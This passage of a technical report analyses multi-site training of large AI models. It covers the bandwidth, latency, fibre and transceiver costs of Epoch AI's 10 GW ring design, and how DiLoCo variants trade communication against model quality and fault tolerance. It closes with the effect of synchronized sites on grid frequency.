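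Distance rules out tensor parallelism between sites. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. If a model has 100 layers and the chips need just one exchange per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, the 200 round trips take 4.2 seconds. Developers divide each batch into smaller microbatches, and the delay recurs for every one.

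With data parallelism, the distance between sites adds delay only once or twice per step, and overlapping communication with the backward pass can hide part of it. The sites can also differ in size. In an example from *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), a campus with three-quarters as many GPUs as its partner would take a batch about three-quarters as large.

Meta arranges its largest jobs this way. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes training on 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, with data parallelism between buildings and tensor parallelism confined to one zone of a building. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings.

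Pipeline parallelism can work better than data parallelism for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts, for any one piece of text. With data parallelism, the chips compute with a small part of the model but have to exchange gradients for all of it. Li and colleagues found that pipeline parallelism was 49.4% faster in a test on 128 GPUs with 128 experts and little bandwidth between two clusters. In their simulation of 100,000 GPUs training an ordinary dense model, pipeline parallelism was up to 6.6% slower.

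### Epoch AI's design for 10 GW

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) gives the most complete public design for a long-distance run. It places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km fibre ring. The data centres would together draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million GPUs.

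In 100 days, at 30% of their peak speed, these GPUs could train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mixture of experts and uses 4 trillion parameters for each token. If the run lasts a time T, uses D tokens in total and takes B tokens per batch, the time available for each step is

t = T × B / D.

A batch of 1.1 billion tokens therefore takes about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows 5% of that, or roughly 250 milliseconds, for the sites to synchronize.

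The sites combine their gradients by passing partial sums around the ring in both directions. Each link carries about one full gradient each way, however many sites there are. For a ring of length L, a model with N parameters, 16 bits per gradient value and a link capacity of W, the exchange takes

s = L × 5 µs/km + 16N / W.

The first term, the time light takes to travel through 4,800 km of glass, is 24 milliseconds. The second is 192 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits per second (Pbps), or 6 million gigabits per second. Epoch AI rounds the total to 220 milliseconds, or 4.6% of a step. Even if none of the exchange overlaps with computing, the run takes at most five days longer.

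The estimate of propagation delay is somewhat low, but the error is not critical. The formula gives a round trip of 10 milliseconds over 1,000 km, half of what NVIDIA measured between its two sites. If the ring's propagation delay were also twice the estimate, the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, or 5.1% of a step.

The assumption about bandwidth is much bolder. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* reports that in 2025 Microsoft described its AI network as supporting up to 400 terabits per second, one-fifteenth of the bandwidth of a single link in Epoch AI's ring. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought 5 petabits per second was reasonable between campuses in one region, but only 1 petabit per second between regions.

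*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls near-synchronous training infeasible over wide-area networks, whose links it describes as long, low-capacity and asymmetric. Epoch AI agrees about ordinary connections, calculating that a 10-gigabit internet line could synchronize a model of only 560 million parameters in under a second. The two sources reach different conclusions because Epoch AI assumes that the developer builds a private network with 600,000 times that capacity.

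### How large a batch can be

The batch size is the least certain number in the design. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond the critical batch size the extra examples add little, so the run needs almost as many steps as before. Epoch AI gets its figure of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from a 2025 study, which found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Li and colleagues put the critical batch size at tens of millions of tokens for recent models, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens.

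The table applies the formula for step time to three batch sizes. The middle row uses the batch size from DeepSeek's training of V3 on about 15 trillion tokens, scaled up by the square-root rule for a run of 2,000 trillion tokens.

| Batch | Number of steps | Time per step | 220 ms as a share of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens | 1.8 million | 4.8 s | 4.6% |
| 730 million tokens | 2.7 million | 3.2 s | 7% |
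| 63 million tokens | 31.7 million | 0.27 s | 81% |

With DeepSeek's actual batch and no overlap, the 100-day run would take 181 days. To keep the slowdown within 5%, the sites would have to synchronize in 14 milliseconds, which is less than light takes to travel round the ring, so extra bandwidth could not achieve it. Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass would help more. That pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 180 milliseconds, and the exchange would still add at least 40 milliseconds, or about 14%.

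A batch this small would be too small for a single site too. Dividing 63 million tokens among 3.7 million GPUs gives each GPU about 17, too few to keep it busy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step at Meta takes about 20 seconds. If 98,000 GPUs need that long, 3.7 million similar ones would finish the same work in about half a second. The critical batch size therefore limits any very large synchronous cluster, and a cluster spread across distant sites reaches that limit at a smaller size.

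If batches can't grow, pipeline parallelism between sites becomes more attractive, because its traffic shrinks with the batch while the gradient stays the same size. Assuming that each layer passes on 30,000 numbers per token, a batch of 63 million tokens would send 0.03 petabits across each boundary in each direction, compared with 1.15 petabits for the gradient. Li and colleagues found this effect with a 17-billion-parameter model. Data parallelism was faster with 176 sequences per batch, the two methods were equally fast at 88, and pipeline parallelism was faster below that. But a pipeline sends many small messages, and the next site may have to wait for each one.

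### What the network costs

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, about $290 million for trenches and fibre and $120 million for switches. Its appendix lists no coherent transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light that can travel hundreds of kilometres. The estimate also excludes amplifiers, which Epoch prices in a footnote at only $2.4 million to $4.8 million for the whole ring.

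The transceivers are the largest expense. A 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at each end, so 23 links need 345,000 transceivers. *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025), by the market research firm Cignal AI, forecast more than 200,000 such modules and more than $1 billion in revenue for 2026. That implies about $5,000 each, or $1.7 billion for the ring. The average link is 209 km long, but Cisco specifies its basic 800-gigabit module for up to 120 km, so most links would need the long-range version.

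Amplifiers are also more expensive than the footnote suggests. The Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025) says a route needs an amplifier site about every 50 miles (80 km), with power, a building and often more than an acre of land. The average link would need two sites, for a total of 46 across all links. Epoch AI's allowance comes to $52,000 to $104,000 per site, and each site would have to amplify about 120 fibre pairs.

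The switch count also seems too low. It provides just enough ports for the fibre links to both neighbours and none for the servers, so it should probably double. Trenching costs have also risen, from the $16.25 per foot that Epoch AI used to a median of $18.00 in 2025, according to the Fiber Broadband Association.

The revised estimate below assumes $3 million per amplifier site.

| 10 GW network | Epoch AI | Revised estimate |
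|---|---|---|
| Trenches and fibre | $290 million | $320 million |
| Switches | $120 million | $230 million |
| Coherent transceivers | Not included | $1.7 billion |
| Amplifier sites | Not included | $140 million |
| Total | $410 million | $2.4 billion |

The total is almost six times Epoch AI's figure but only 1% of the roughly $240 billion that Epoch AI gives for the data centres and their racks, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is affordable still holds.

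Supply of the parts could be a bigger obstacle than their cost. The ring's transceivers would cost almost as much as the entire 2025 market for coherent pluggable modules, which was worth $1.8 billion according to Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026). In June 2026, Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reported that component shortages were slowing the usual fall in optical part prices, and that suppliers were competing to fill Meta's orders for long-range modules.

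### Experiments over real distances

NVIDIA tested long-distance data parallelism in 2025 with Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, about 1,000 km apart. The two-site run kept over 96% of the single-site throughput. It used 49% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed for training, down from 51% at one site.

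Three techniques kept the loss small. The GPUs at each site first combined their gradients locally, so that each held one slice of the result. Matching GPUs then exchanged slices between the cities, and each site distributed the results internally. NVIDIA also divided the optimizer's working data among the GPUs within each site instead of across both, so less of it had to travel between sites. Finally, the software split the long-distance messages into pieces and sent them while the GPUs were computing.

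The experiment shows that a synchronous run can work despite 21 milliseconds of delay. It is weaker evidence about bandwidth, because NVIDIA did not publish the link's capacity. At 16 bits per value, the gradient was 5.4 terabits, about 1/200 the size of the gradient in Epoch AI's design, and the run used fewer than a thousandth as many GPUs. It also connected only two sites, so only one link had to keep working.

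The larger tests published in 2026 cover much shorter distances. At Meta, 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, about 1/120 of the one-way delay between NVIDIA's sites. To study longer routes, Li and colleagues connected two GPU clusters through up to 500 km of spooled fibre. Exchange times mostly rose in proportion to distance, but the largest all-reduce needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

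They also simulated data parallelism on 100,000 GPUs with a link delay of 1,000 microseconds, the delay over about 200 km of fibre. Steps took 7% longer than with a delay of 50 microseconds. When the network also lost one packet in 5,000, steps took 30% longer, because the standard protocol resends everything from the missing packet onward and each recovery takes at least one round trip.

This is a more serious challenge to Epoch AI's 5% than the propagation delay is. Epoch AI expects about one resent packet per exchange, based on the error rate of good fibre. But congested switches also drop packets, and Li and colleagues report that losses between Meta's regions are more than 20 times those within a building. They suggest sending redundant data in advance so the receiver can reconstruct a missing packet without a resend, though this would use some of the link's capacity.

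Commercial links still carry far less than a petabit per second. WhiteFiber (2026) reports 111 terabits per second over 83 km in its own tests, about a fiftieth of the capacity of one link in Epoch AI's ring. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company began selling the service in October 2026, using 12 strands of leased fibre between two data centres.

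### Failures, permits and construction time

At this scale, a synchronous run has to survive constant hardware failures wherever its chips are. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, and that restarting all the GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. Goodput, the share of allocated chip time spent on useful training steps, would then be 44%. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure every 29 seconds and never finish restarting.

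Meta's solution suits a run split by data parallelism. Each group of several thousand GPUs holds a full copy of the model, and if one chip fails, only its group drops out of training. When the group returns, it copies the current model from its peers and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which its copy matches the others again. On 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised goodput to 80%. An experiment with 256 GPUs showed no significant effect on model quality.

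Splitting a run adds the risk of a cut cable. A ring can survive one cut because the remaining links still connect every site. Partial sums can then travel to the middle of the chain and back in about the same time as before the cut. A second cut would separate the sites into two groups. The Fiber Broadband Association says large operators now want three or four separate routes out of each data centre, which would add to the trenching cost.

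Permits probably affect the schedule more than the budget. Epoch AI expects interstate construction permits to be complex, and the Fiber Broadband Association says continuous rights-of-way are hard to find. Converge Digest's *Lightpath to Build 392-Mile Columbus–Chicago Fiber Corridor* gives late 2028 as the target for a route about 630 km long. A 500-mile (800 km) route from St. Louis to Tulsa should be ready in the third quarter of 2027, according to JSA's *LSC Supports AI Innovation With New Dark Fiber Route*. A 1 GW campus can take about as long to build as these routes, so a developer would have to start the fibre and the buildings at about the same time.

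Existing routes can shorten the wait. Many have empty conduits through which an operator can pull a new cable, and new cables often contain 864 or 1,728 strands, while Epoch AI's design needs about 240. More than 5,000 miles of an 8,000-mile expansion by the network company Zayo follow corridors where it already has fibre, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. But operators still have to equip the amplifier sites, and Zayo needed 13 on a recently completed 622-mile (1,000 km) route.

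### The 5 GW run over five sites

Epoch AI's method also works for the 5 GW successor, divided into five 1 GW sites. Suppose neighbouring sites are 500 km apart on a 2,500 km ring, the run again lasts 100 days, and the ratios between parameters, tokens and computation stay the same. Half the computation then supports a model and a dataset that are each smaller by a factor of √2. The figures for five sites use the longer delay that NVIDIA measured, 10 microseconds per kilometre.

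| | Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 5 GW over five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 72 trillion parameters | 51 trillion parameters |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens | 1,400 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens | 930 million tokens |
| Time per step | 4.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Capacity of each link | 6 Pbps | 3.2 Pbps |
| Time to synchronize | 220 ms | 280 ms |
| Share of a step, without overlap | 4.6% | 5% |

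This network would cost about $470 million: $200 million for 40,000 transceivers, $157 million for trenches and fibre, $90 million for 30 amplifier sites and $27 million for switches. That is 0.2% of the $220 billion cost of the data centres and less than the price of a battery sized to match the 5 GW cluster's power swing.

A 5% slowdown wastes capacity worth $11 billion, far more than the fibre costs, so a developer should buy more bandwidth than the 5% target requires. Doubling each link to 6.4 Pbps would cost about $240 million more, plus some amplifiers. It would cut the exchange to about 150 milliseconds, or 2.7% of a step, and save time worth about $5 billion. Overlapping the exchange with computation could save most of the remaining lost time, although NVIDIA still lost nearly 4% with overlap.

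These figures depend on the step being long. If it took two seconds, as in the reference case, the 280-millisecond exchange would add 14% to it. With a batch of 63 million tokens, the step would last 0.39 seconds and the exchange would add 73%. The estimate also leaves out resent packets, backup routes, land rights, maintenance, the optical equipment that combines channels on one fibre, and the expense of building and staffing five campuses instead of one. Most would add to the construction budget, but packet loss could slow every step.

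Bandwidth is the other condition. The exchange would take 0.84 seconds, or 15% of a step, at 1 Pbps per link, and more than a third of a step at 400 Tbps. A developer who can't get petabit links would have to overlap most of the exchange with computation or use an algorithm that needs less bandwidth, such as the one in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

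## Changing the algorithm so that sites synchronize rarely

A developer who can't get petabit links can let each site train by itself for many steps and merge the sites' models only occasionally. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method for this, Distributed Low-Communication training. Unlike adding fibre, using DiLoCo changes how the model learns and can make it better or worse.

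### One round of DiLoCo

All sites start a round with the same parameters θ. Site m then trains on its own share of the data for H inner steps and ends with parameters θₘ. It usually uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. Inside each site the chips still synchronize at every inner step, but the sites exchange nothing until the round ends. Each of the M sites then works out how far its parameters have moved, and together they average the differences:

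Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

DiLoCo treats this average as if it were a gradient and calls it the outer gradient. The outer step applies it with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of earlier outer gradients:

v′ = μv + Δ

θ′ = θ − η × (Δ + μv′).

Here μ is the momentum, usually 0.9, and η is the outer learning rate. Every site starts the next round from θ′ but keeps its own AdamW state.

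Suppose two sites train a model with η = 0.4, and one parameter starts at 1.00. After H inner steps the parameter is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other, so Δ is 0.08. In the first round v is zero, which makes v′ 0.08. The parameter falls by 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.072) = 0.061, to 0.939, while plain averaging would have moved it to 0.92. If the next round again gives a Δ of 0.08, v′ grows to 0.152 and the step to 0.087, which is more than the sites moved on average. The outer step starts small and grows when successive rounds move the parameter in the same direction. In the 2023 experiments, plain averaging performed poorly and Nesterov momentum gave the best results.

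Each exchange carries as much data as a synchronous exchange of gradients, but it happens only once every H steps. The chips wait during the exchange. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet with H = 100. Its sites computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7, so the chips waited about 16% of the time.

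### Streaming DiLoCo

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this waiting. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers and synchronized the fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites synchronize one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronizations, so the total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic falls. For a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, it falls by a factor of eight.

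The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives a few steps later, each site applies the outer step to the old shared version of the fragment and blends the result with its current local version. On a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to 10 inner steps raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.2%. The group recommends a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays saved little extra time.

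Finally, the sites send each value in 4 bits. This did no measurable harm, but replacing some values with zeros did. With all three changes and two copies of the model, a 1-billion-parameter run on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as synchronous training (2.45) and exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418.

In the group's simulations, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) were enough to keep chips computing 95% of the time when training models of 1 to 100 billion parameters. Synchronous training needed 100 to 300 Gbps. The requirement stayed low for the largest model because its steps took longer, which left more time to send data. A frontier developer would lose much of that benefit, because larger models are normally trained on larger clusters, which shortens the steps again.

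### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, all sites still have to move through the steps together, so a slow or broken site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by dividing the chips into learners, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains without waiting for the others. A site can contain one or more learners.

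A central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors, holds the shared model. After every inner step, each learner sends it the number of steps and tokens processed since that learner's last update. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It then collects the fragment from them, merges the versions, takes the outer step and sends out the result. Each learner overwrites its own version when the new one arrives.

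The team mostly used a quorum of one, so that a single working learner could keep the run going. An update from one learner is a poor substitute for an average, however, so the synchronizer waits a little longer for others when this delays nobody. If a fragment has τ inner steps to make the round trip, the spare time is

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize).

If each step takes six seconds, τ = 2, reaching the quorum takes one second and synchronizing takes five, then the slack is six seconds. The extra wait, or grace window, must be shorter than the slack.

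The synchronizer also weights each learner by tokens × (tokens / steps), with tokens counted in millions here. A healthy learner that processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 24. A learner at half speed processes 12 million in 12 steps and gets 12. A learner that has lost half its chips processes 12 million in 24 steps and gets 6, because its smaller batches give noisier updates.

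A learner resumes from its slightly outdated copy of the model after a short interruption. If the interruption was long, it instead copies the model and optimizer state from a healthy learner while the rest of the run continues.

### The results of April 2026

Google DeepMind's announcement combined results from several experiments. Douillard reports that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps across eight data centres, compared with 198 Gbps for synchronous training. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. The lower figure assumes 4-bit messages. With 16-bit messages it would be 3.3 Gbps, still one-sixtieth of the synchronous figure.

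The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, connected at 2 to 5 Gbps. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre, which shows that real distances need not slow the algorithm down. It was also more than 20 times as fast as synchronous training over the same links. This second comparison is less useful, and Decoupled DiLoCo calls it "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth.

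The announcement gives an average benchmark score of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for synchronous training. These averages closely match the paper's results for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens and tested on 14 text and image benchmarks. The 0.3-point difference between the two methods is too small to matter, because the synchronous model's image average varied between 58.5% and 59.4% across simulated failure rates.

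In shorter runs, synchronous training did better on images. With 5-billion-parameter models trained on only 72 billion tokens, it beat DiLoCo on all seven image benchmarks and averaged 49.3% against 47.2%. At 9 billion parameters, the image averages were 56.2% for synchronous training and 55.3% for DiLoCo. The text averages were almost equal at both sizes. Longer training seems to close the image gap. With a 2-billion-parameter model, DiLoCo was slightly behind on images after 26 billion tokens and 1.5 points ahead after 1.3 trillion.

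### Goodput when chips fail

The goodput figures come from a simulation in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, a chip fails every 26 seconds on average.

| Goodput | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One cluster, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Four learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
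| Eight learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |

An elastic cluster drops the group of chips that contains the fault and continues with the rest, but the whole cluster pauses for tens of seconds while it reorganizes. If the chips are split among eight learners, only an eighth of them pause. As a rule of thumb, M learners achieve the same goodput as a single cluster with 1/M as many chips. In the table, for example, eight learners on 1.2 million chips reach 88% goodput, the same as one elastic cluster of 150,000 chips.

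The announcement compares 88% with 27%, the figure for a cluster in which every failure stops all the chips. Nobody would run a million chips that way. Google already uses elastic training, and Meta's fault-tolerant method works similarly, so the elastic cluster's 58% is the fairer baseline. Measured against that, eight learners do about 1.5 times as much useful work, not 3.3 times.

The assumed failure rate is also high. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs, or about one failure per GPU every 3.4 years. At the chip density of Epoch AI's 10 GW design, the 5 GW successor would have about 1.85 million GPUs. At the estimated rate, they would fail about as often as 540,000 of the simulated chips, so goodput would be around 70% as one elastic cluster and around 90% with five learners.

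That is a large gain, but a developer could also get it at a single 5 GW campus by dividing the campus into five learners. Goodput also doesn't measure how much the model improves in each step, and a DiLoCo step may improve it less than a synchronous one.

### Quality, number of sites and length of a round

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of quality in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with DiLoCo (H = 30) and with synchronous training, using the same number of tokens for both methods and tuning each separately. The table shows how far DiLoCo's final loss was above or below that of synchronous training.

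| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Using more copies of the model makes the result worse, but this effect shrinks as the model gets larger. From these runs the group derived scaling laws, formulas that predict loss and the best settings from model size. It then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with the predicted settings, and DiLoCo beat synchronous training as predicted. Part of the advantage comes from the outer momentum, which lowered the loss even with a single copy.

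Making up a 1% difference in loss takes a lot of computation. In the group's synchronous runs, loss fell by about 6% each time the model size doubled, and each doubling took four times the computation. At 2.4 billion parameters, an eight-copy run would therefore need about a quarter more computation to match synchronous training, and a four-copy run about 6% more. Epoch AI interprets the same data more pessimistically and equates eight copies with a 1.5-fold loss of training compute. For the 5 GW run, a quarter more computation would be like adding a sixth site just to offset the algorithm.

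The penalty may disappear in larger models. If both loss curves keep their present slopes, training with eight copies would match synchronous training at between 12 and 31 billion parameters, depending on which runs are used to fit the slopes. But the 5 GW successor's model would have 51 trillion parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the largest model in the study.

Longer rounds also reduce quality. In the 2023 experiments, with a 150-million-parameter model, increasing H from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%, equivalent to about 1% in loss. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) varied H with four copies of a 134-million-parameter model. DiLoCo's loss was about 2.96 for H between 10 and 30 and rose to 3.02 at H = 75. Loss was also higher at H = 5, but that may be because the group didn't retune the other settings.

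Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than synchronous training does. This advantage could matter a great deal at 5 GW, because batch size was the least certain assumption in the dedicated-fibre design.

### Retuning and memory

Adding sites also shrinks the outer step. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the learners' parameter differences are almost perpendicular to one another. The average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√M as long as each one, so with five learners it is about 45% as long. A developer who adds a site would normally have to retune the outer optimizer, but averaging lengths and directions separately avoids most of this. With 16 learners, using this method for everything except the model's word-embedding layer raised the average image score from 28.2% to 33.6%.

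Memory is a smaller problem. Synchronous training with AdamW stores three numbers per parameter, and DiLoCo adds two, for the old shared model and the outer momentum. Streaming DiLoCo needs these extra numbers for only one fragment of the model at a time, so it can keep most of them in ordinary computer memory. A 100-billion-parameter model then needs only about 2% more chip memory. For the 51-trillion-parameter model, the two extra numbers would take up 408 terabytes at each site, or about 1.1 gigabytes per GPU.

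### Does the damage appear only after fine-tuning?

In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a 550-million-parameter chatbot with eight workers and H = 100. Pretraining looked stable, but after fine-tuning the model scored 0.016 on a combined chat benchmark, compared with 0.119 for the synchronous version. Switching to synchronous training for the later stages didn't help. They suggest that the workers' internal representations had drifted apart and that later training couldn't repair this.

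The Decoupled DiLoCo team found no such collapse when it fine-tuned its 5-billion-parameter models. The DiLoCo model scored 35.4% on a mathematics test and 18.6% on a knowledge test, while the synchronous model scored 23.8% and 21.4%. The team thinks Acker and colleagues' model was already worse after pretraining, and the reported loss gaps support this. Acker and colleagues report a gap of 0.15 to 0.20, while Charles and colleagues, who used a shorter round, report only 0.045 for the same model size and number of copies. Poor tuning is a more likely explanation for the collapse than irreversible drift, but a developer should still fine-tune and test a DiLoCo model before committing to a full-scale run.

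### Stale updates

An update is stale if the model has changed since a site computed it. Overlapping communication with training causes some staleness, and the harm grows with the delay. In the simplest scheme, which Kopyshevskiy and colleagues call Delayed DiLoCo, the sites apply each outer gradient a full round late. With a 500-million-parameter model and H = 30, this delay raised the loss from 2.557 to 2.675.

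Their own method, LACCO, lets sites keep training throughout the exchange without using old updates. Each site keeps two versions of the model and trains one while the parameter differences from the other travel between sites. The versions then swap roles. The loss was 2.561, almost the same as when the sites wait. LACCO made training 1.9 times as fast as ordinary DiLoCo on 0.5 Gbps links, but only 1.07 times as fast on 5 Gbps links, where sites spend little time waiting anyway. The group tested at most 500 million parameters and 16 workers.

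*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lets the sites' models differ slightly. The sites average their parameters in the background during the next round, and random pairs of sites can also exchange their latest changes at the end of a round. If an exchange fails, the models agree less closely for a while, but the run doesn't stop. In a simplified analysis, removing all the waiting at most doubles the upper bound on the models' expected squared distance from one another. On models of up to about a billion parameters, training progress was comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's.

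These variants matter most on slow connections. In the five-site run, a step takes 5.7 seconds. If the sites divide the model into 24 fragments, sending one fragment at 16 bits takes about a third of a second at 100 terabits per second (Tbps). The sites would have the result well within one inner step, and staleness that small did no visible harm in the Streaming DiLoCo tests.

### Unequal sites

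Staleness becomes more serious when sites run at very different speeds. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) simulated five workers whose steps took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds. The fastest supplied 58% of all updates. Updates from the two slowest arrived, on average, after the shared model had changed 14 to 17 times. HeLoCo compares each part of a late update with the current outer momentum and weakens the component that points the opposite way. This lowered the final training loss from 7.89 to 7.35. The models were tiny, and with losses above 7 they had learned little, so the result is better evidence of how the mechanism works than of its value in a large run.

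Decoupled DiLoCo tested a more realistic mixture of eight learners on two kinds of Google's AI chips. The slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18%, with another 10% of random variation added.

| Rule for the synchronizer | Goodput | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Proceed after one report | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Proceed after one report plus grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

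Without the grace window, the synchronizer often merged only one learner's work at a time, and quality fell sharply. Five identical 1 GW sites might not need the window, but a developer who builds them over several years will probably end up with different chips.

Decoupling also makes part-time sites useful. In one experiment, the number of learners doubled for part of the run while total computation stayed the same. Decoupled DiLoCo finished 25% sooner, while synchronous training took 2% longer because it lost time to reorganizing and slower exchanges.

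### What the five-site run needs

The choice of algorithm depends mainly on the links the developer can get. One exchange of the 51-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per value sends 816 terabits over each link. The table gives the link capacity for the 5 GW run with 5.7-second steps. The overlapped synchronous figure is scaled up from the Decoupled DiLoCo simulation in proportion to model size and step length. The figures without overlap allow the chips to wait 5% of the time. These figures exclude the signal's travel time, which is why the dedicated-fibre design had slightly more capacity, 3,200 Tbps per link.

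| Method | Capacity of each link |
|---|---|
| Synchronous, no overlap | 2,900 Tbps |
| Synchronous, overlapped with the backward pass | about 350 Tbps |
| DiLoCo, H = 30, no overlap | 95 Tbps |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, no overlap | 29 Tbps |
| Overlapped fragments, H = 24, 16 bits | 6 Tbps |
| Overlapped fragments, H = 24, 4 bits | 1.5 Tbps |

Even the last figure is about 1,800 times the 0.84 Gbps in Google DeepMind's announcement, so ordinary internet connections would be too slow for a run of this size. But the 111 Tbps that WhiteFiber measured between two data centres would be enough for plain DiLoCo with H = 30, at least over that distance.

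A multi-site run needs no change to the learning algorithm if its links carry several hundred terabits per second or more. In that case, the developer should prefer synchronous training unless tests at much larger scale confirm that DiLoCo's penalty disappears. The dedicated network for five sites would cost about 0.2% as much as the data centres, so an algorithm that wasted even 0.2% of their computation would cancel the saving on fibre. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with four copies of the model wasted about 6% of the computation.

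On links of around 100 Tbps, the developer needs infrequent outer steps, but H can stay near 30, where the measured loss of quality is small. Fragments and overlap are useful at this bandwidth but optional. They become necessary below about 30 Tbps, because longer rounds alone would reduce quality too much. The developer would need 4-bit messages only below about 6 Tbps.

Smaller batches would strengthen the case for DiLoCo. With 63 million tokens per batch and 0.39-second steps, synchronous training would need more than 3,000 Tbps even if it overlapped the gradient exchange with the entire backward pass. DiLoCo with overlapped fragments and H = 24 would need 87 Tbps at 16 bits.

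The quorum, grace window and token weighting protect the run from failures and unequal speeds, which matters however fast the links are. A run over five sites needs some way to continue when one site drops out, but Meta's fault-tolerant version of synchronous training could also provide it. If the developer chooses Decoupled DiLoCo, the links need spare capacity for recovery. A returning site has to copy the model and its optimizer state within H steps to avoid holding up the others, which at 16 bits per value would take about 18 Tbps on top of the normal traffic.

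## Checking whether splitting relieves the grid

With enough fibre or a suitable algorithm, a developer can run the 5 GW successor as five 1 GW sites. *From Barrier to Bridge* argues that if the same chips were spread across hundreds of sites, fluctuations in their independent workloads would partly cancel and demand would become smooth again. But five sites training one model may not be independent, so the benefit depends on how closely they are synchronized and which grid each one draws from.

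### Synchronous sites on one grid

In a synchronous run, all sites compute and pause together, apart from the time a signal needs to travel between them. A delay τ shifts a component of frequency f by a phase angle of

φ = 360° × f × τ.

Two equal swings with a phase difference of φ add up to cos(φ/2) times the sum they would reach in phase. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around Epoch AI's 4,800 km ring, so the delay between any two sites is at most that long. At 0.5 Hz, a 24-millisecond delay produces a phase difference of 4.3 degrees, and the two swings still reach 99.9% of their in-phase sum.

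Five synchronous sites that each swing by 400 MW therefore disturb the grid's overall balance as much as one campus that swings by 2,000 MW. Frequency on the Texas-sized grid from the earlier estimate would still move up and down by 0.25 Hz.

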